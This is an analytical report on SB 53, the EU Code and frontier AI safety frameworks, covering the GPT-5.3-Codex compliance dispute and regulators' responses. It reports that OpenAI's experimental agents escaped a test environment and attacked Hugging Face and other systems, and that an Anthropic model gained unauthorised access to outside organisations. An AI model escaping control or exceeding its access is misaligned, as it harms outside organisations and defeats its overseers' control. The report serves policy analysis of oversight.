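The opposing view is that the laws mostly gave legal force to what the leading companies were already doing. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it described SB 53 as "formalizing achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project and a critic of the industry, similarly told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

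CSIS explains the resemblance as "coevolution", in which companies and governments developed their approaches together. Many of the same people were involved throughout. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then led one of the groups that drafted the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California report behind SB 53 and was a vice-chair of another Code group. The same few companies advised regulators in both California and the EU. CSIS also cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that found substantial agreement between companies' existing frameworks and the Code.

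Companies also helped keep the laws close to their existing practice by opposing stricter ones. Meta lobbied against SB 1047 and opposed the RAISE Act through several industry groups, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Legislators then removed the requirement for outside audits from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so companies had less to add to their frameworks.

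This shared history weakens one part of the test. If legislators copied an idea from companies' frameworks, finding it in a later framework doesn't show that the law influenced that framework. Capability thresholds are an example, since Anthropic was using them before either law existed. Better evidence comes from details that began in a statute, such as SB 53's figure of 50 deaths, which Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have adopted.

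The codification argument is persuasive about much of what the frameworks contain but less so about their dates, because a law can require little that is new and still determine when a company writes its practices down. Codification also doesn't explain all of the contents, because companies had begun to drop some of their earlier practices. METR's March 2025 edition shows that OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. By the December edition, OpenAI had stopped tracking these risks. It restored them in May 2026 in the document it wrote for California and the EU, which places persuasion under the Code's heading of harmful manipulation.

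## Do the mandated frameworks bind the companies that wrote them?

The frameworks have bound the companies only weakly so far. As of 8 December 2026, neither California nor the EU appears to have penalised a developer for breaking its framework. The first public allegation of a breach depended on how to interpret the company's own wording. After AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, California concluded that SB 53 did not require the break-ins to be reported. The state has since sued OpenAI under older laws and proposed safety rules that would not be written by the companies themselves.

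### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow its own framework, so vague promises are legally safer than firm ones. To win a case, California's attorney general must show what the framework required, which is hard if the company promised only to act "as appropriate".

Vague wording also helps a company under the law's ban on misleading statements, because its claim to have followed its framework is easier to defend if the text can be read in several ways.

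Companies don't yet know how much legal risk they run. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework "remains legally unclear". *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law. A company could respond by keeping every promise carefully, but it is easier to make fewer promises.

The fines probably do little to change that calculation, since California's maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny for these companies. A federal bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would fine companies up to $250,000 a day for each violation, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Its fine for a single violation could exceed California's maximum by the fifth day.

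The ban on misleading statements is probably the better deterrent, because it also covers what a company tells customers, investors and reporters about catastrophic risk. Weakening the framework doesn't protect a company that keeps advertising safeguards it doesn't have. The company would also have to tone down its public claims, which could drive away customers and safety-minded staff.

Vague wording protects companies less in the EU, where the AI Office can tell a signatory that its framework falls short of the Code. But the Commission could fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework only if the company had also infringed the AI Act.

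Companies' behaviour since the laws arrived only partly fits the incentive to avoid firm promises. xAI's behaviour fits, since it dropped its two numerical limits when it rewrote its framework for the EU Code. Anthropic abandoned a commitment to pause, but this is weaker evidence because the commitment was in a voluntary policy that SB 53 did not oblige the company to follow. Vague promises were common before any law required frameworks, so the laws can't have created the problem, though they may have given companies a new reason not to fix it.

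### How little the voluntary policies promised

Stelling and colleagues measured that earlier vagueness in the most detail. They scored each of twelve companies on 65 criteria and recorded the passages that supported each score, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. When they weighted the criteria and combined the scores, Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

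They also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, triple the median. The table breaks down both figures.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
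| Analysis: setting risk limits and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a post similar to an executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors. Banks and other high-risk businesses commonly have both, so AI companies could adopt them without waiting for new research. In analysis, by contrast, even the best company on each criterion did poorly. Stelling and colleagues suggest that analysis may depend on methods researchers are still developing.

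The 54% figure weakens the argument that firmer commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor has already made each of them. But it doesn't show that one company could make them all at once. A firm may have accepted strict rules on governance partly because it stayed flexible elsewhere.

The criteria are also open to dispute. They come from an earlier risk management scheme whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote this study, and all its authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes stricter risk management. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes.

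Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies develop their own practices than at helping outsiders hold those companies to account. That is a serious problem for SB 53, which relies on the frameworks for accountability. But their study, published in December 2025 before SB 53 took effect, scored companies' voluntary policies. Nobody appears to have applied the study's 65 criteria to the compliance frameworks that followed.

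The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index provides only weak evidence of whether SB 53 improved companies' frameworks. The index grades companies on "Safety Frameworks", and SB 53 took effect between its December 2025 and July 2026 editions. However, the institute changed its reviewers between the two, so a company's grade could change because a new reviewer was stricter or more generous. The July edition also overlooked the frameworks that xAI and OpenAI had written for SB 53, so readers can't use those two companies' grades to judge whether the legal duty led to better documents.

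Grading the frameworks also doesn't show whether companies follow them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have rarely assessed compliance, partly because most frameworks are recent and companies publish little about how they apply them. There are also no standardised external audits. Outsiders can therefore spot a possible breach mainly when a company's own publications seem to contradict each other, which is how the first accusation under SB 53 arose.

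### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can carry out long programming tasks, in early February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI treated the model as its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed the threshold, but it applied the safeguards for that level.

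Fortune (2026) reported that those safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and limiting advanced capabilities to trusted users. These measures mainly address people who might misuse the model.

According to Nolan, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI would have broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53.

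OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company had written in its safety report that a model needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report.

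Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

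Another weakness of OpenAI's reply is that it treats similar uncertainties differently. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model's cyber abilities were High, so it assumed that the model was dangerous. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on indirect tests, which suggested that the model lacked it. That is defensible if the tests were good, but outsiders would need to see more of the evidence to judge.

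The legal question is who decides what an unclear framework means. If OpenAI thought its text was too broad, it could have revised the framework and published its reasons under SB 53's rule on material changes. Instead, it explained its reading in the report that accompanied the model. If courts routinely accepted such explanations, a company could narrow a promise when it became inconvenient and call the change a clarification. But a court doesn't have to accept a company's reading, and no court has ruled on this one.

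The disclosure that SB 53 requires did help a small watchdog raise the alarm within days, because OpenAI had published both its framework and its reading of the disputed passage, and the watchdog could compare them. Enforcement is up to the attorney general, whose office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have brought a case over the release or announced that OpenAI had complied.

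A similar accusation would be harder to make now, because the framework OpenAI has since written for SB 53 has no direct equivalent of the disputed safeguard.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed that November, describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

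According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also gained access to foreign government databases containing health information and to critical systems inside OpenAI. The company has told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

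These incidents resemble the loss of control described in frameworks. Yet the state said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This seems to be because developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, and no such harm from the attack has come to light.

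The law's separate duty to report deceptive models might have applied, since it does not depend on harm. But a model can leave a badly secured test environment without deceiving anyone, and applying the duty would also require showing that the escape made a catastrophe materially more likely. One could reasonably argue that it did, since hundreds of agents attacked another company for days, but the state evidently took a narrower view.

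The duty to follow a framework is broader than the duty to report, because a framework must also cover models a company uses internally. If OpenAI had promised particular controls on such models and then failed to apply them, it could have violated the law without owing the state an incident report. It could still argue that its promises concerned catastrophes and that this attack was not one.

This gap undermines a central purpose of SB 53, which is to give legislators evidence about new risks before a disaster. Near misses are especially useful evidence, but the law exempts most of them from reporting. California apparently learned from the attorney general's investigation how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents. If no victim had come forward, OpenAI might not have disclosed the figure.

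Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. Wiener has an interest in defending that bill, but its requirements for yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down addressed the problem more directly than a duty to publish a plan does.

The EU's rules look broader as written, since signatories of the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

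Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, while OpenAI's agents ran on experimental versions. But the Code requires signatories to manage risks during development, and an experimental model that can attack a company over the internet can attack one in Europe even if it isn't sold there.

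### What regulators have done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted against OpenAI without openly using SB 53. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

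| Date in 2026 | Regulator | Step | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | California attorney general | Declined to confirm or deny an investigation of the GPT-5.3-Codex release | SB 53 |
| 24 August | AI Office | Sent its first formal requests for information to model providers | EU AI Act |
| End of September | California attorney general | Served a subpoena on OpenAI over its models' incidents | General investigation |
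| By 14 October | AI Office | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins | EU AI Act |
| 16 November | California attorney general | Sued OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws |
| 7 December | California attorney general | Said his office was monitoring companies' compliance | SB 53 |

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger the community, but not SB 53. The state could still raise SB 53 in the case, because the unfair competition law prohibits any unlawful business practice. But its choice of main claims suggests that it found the older laws more useful.

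The older laws offer remedies that suit the problem better. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas under the older laws the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to end the danger and pay penalties. These laws also don't require harm on the scale of a catastrophe, so Bonta can accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose incidents promptly even though the state had said SB 53 did not require a report of the main one.

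Bonta's argument relies heavily on OpenAI's statements about itself. He alleges that the company assured the public it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI has yet to answer these claims in court, and a judge may reject them. If they succeed, a company's voluntary promises could expose it to liability even when it keeps them in a separate document from its frontier AI framework.

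The investigation also shows how much the state still depends on companies for information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the subpoenas produced so little, an official checking a company's framework using only its published reports would have even less to work with.

The AI Office has stronger powers to inspect models but, as far as the public can tell, has only requested information. Mätzler dates its first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mills reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright, but dates them to 1 September. One of the dates may be wrong, or the office may have sent a second batch.

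In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president for technology, confirmed that the office had begun enforcing the rules. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the office's requests to the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had already seen documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report.

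Requests for information are a normal start to an investigation, and four months is not long for a new regulator. But the office may struggle to go much further with many companies at once. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, about one for each company that Mills says received a request. The Commission has opened complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on other companies' models, and whistleblowers, which may help the unit decide what to examine.

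The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or restricted a model under its new powers. It may have criticised frameworks in private, since it receives the full texts and must keep them confidential. Outsiders therefore have less evidence about enforcement in the EU than in California, where a lawsuit is public from the day the state files it.

### California proposes standards of its own

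Governor Newsom responded to the break-ins in September with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He asked four outside experts, including the AI governance scholars Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, to advise the state on updating its safety laws. He also told agencies to speed up the implementation of two recently signed laws on independent checks. SB 813 creates a system for organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

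The state released its recommendations on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The most important change is that the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline safety standards. Companies would also need independent tests throughout training, development and deployment, and would have to report more kinds of incidents. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors (recursive self-improvement).

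These recommendations abandon SB 53's central idea that companies should design their own safety practices. The advantage is that companies can't weaken standards they don't write. The disadvantage, which the advisers behind SB 53 warned about in 2025, is that officials who know less than the companies may write rules that soon become outdated.

On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which includes part of this programme. Encode and another advocacy group, the Secure AI Project, also sponsor the bill, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said it would apply to the five developers moving fastest, but did not name them.

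| Question | SB 53 | Governor's recommendations | Becker's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | The company, in its framework | The state | The state, for self-improving AI |
| Who checks the company? | Outsiders only if the company involves them | Independent testers at every stage | Independent evaluators, who verify monthly reports |
| What must the company report? | Its framework, transparency reports and certain incidents | More kinds of incidents | How it divides computing power between safety and new capabilities |
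| Can the state stop dangerous work? | No such power | Yes, by ordering a shutdown or capping self-improvement | Yes, by limiting some research and delaying internal use |

Under the bill, a developer could devote only a limited share of its computing power to recursive self-improvement and would have to wait before using a new model to train others. California's emergency services office would review both limits every three months. A later account, Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), suggests that the office could intervene only after certain findings about the pace or danger of AI development. In that case, the limits might come too late if progress is very fast, whereas standing limits would constrain companies from the start.

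A limit on the share of computing power is far more precise than most promises in companies' frameworks, but it has weaknesses. If the cap were 10%, a company that doubled its total computing power could double its work on self-improving AI without breaking the rule. Companies would also have an incentive to classify ambiguous work in their own favor. Training a model to find flaws in software, for example, could count as safety research or as a new capability. The independent evaluators would have to settle such cases, and Becker said the cost of their work was still undecided.

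Senator Jerry McNerney introduced two related bills the same day. One would temporarily ban the development of recursive self-improvement, and the other would require continuous human oversight with the help of outside evaluators. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package also includes safety standards and plans for shutting down unsafe AI in an emergency.

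None of this is law yet, and the legislature removed outside audits from SB 53 in 2025 to satisfy opponents. Opposition may be weaker now, since OpenAI itself asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But a company could support a tougher disclosure law and still oppose a cap on research. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bill the legislature passes.
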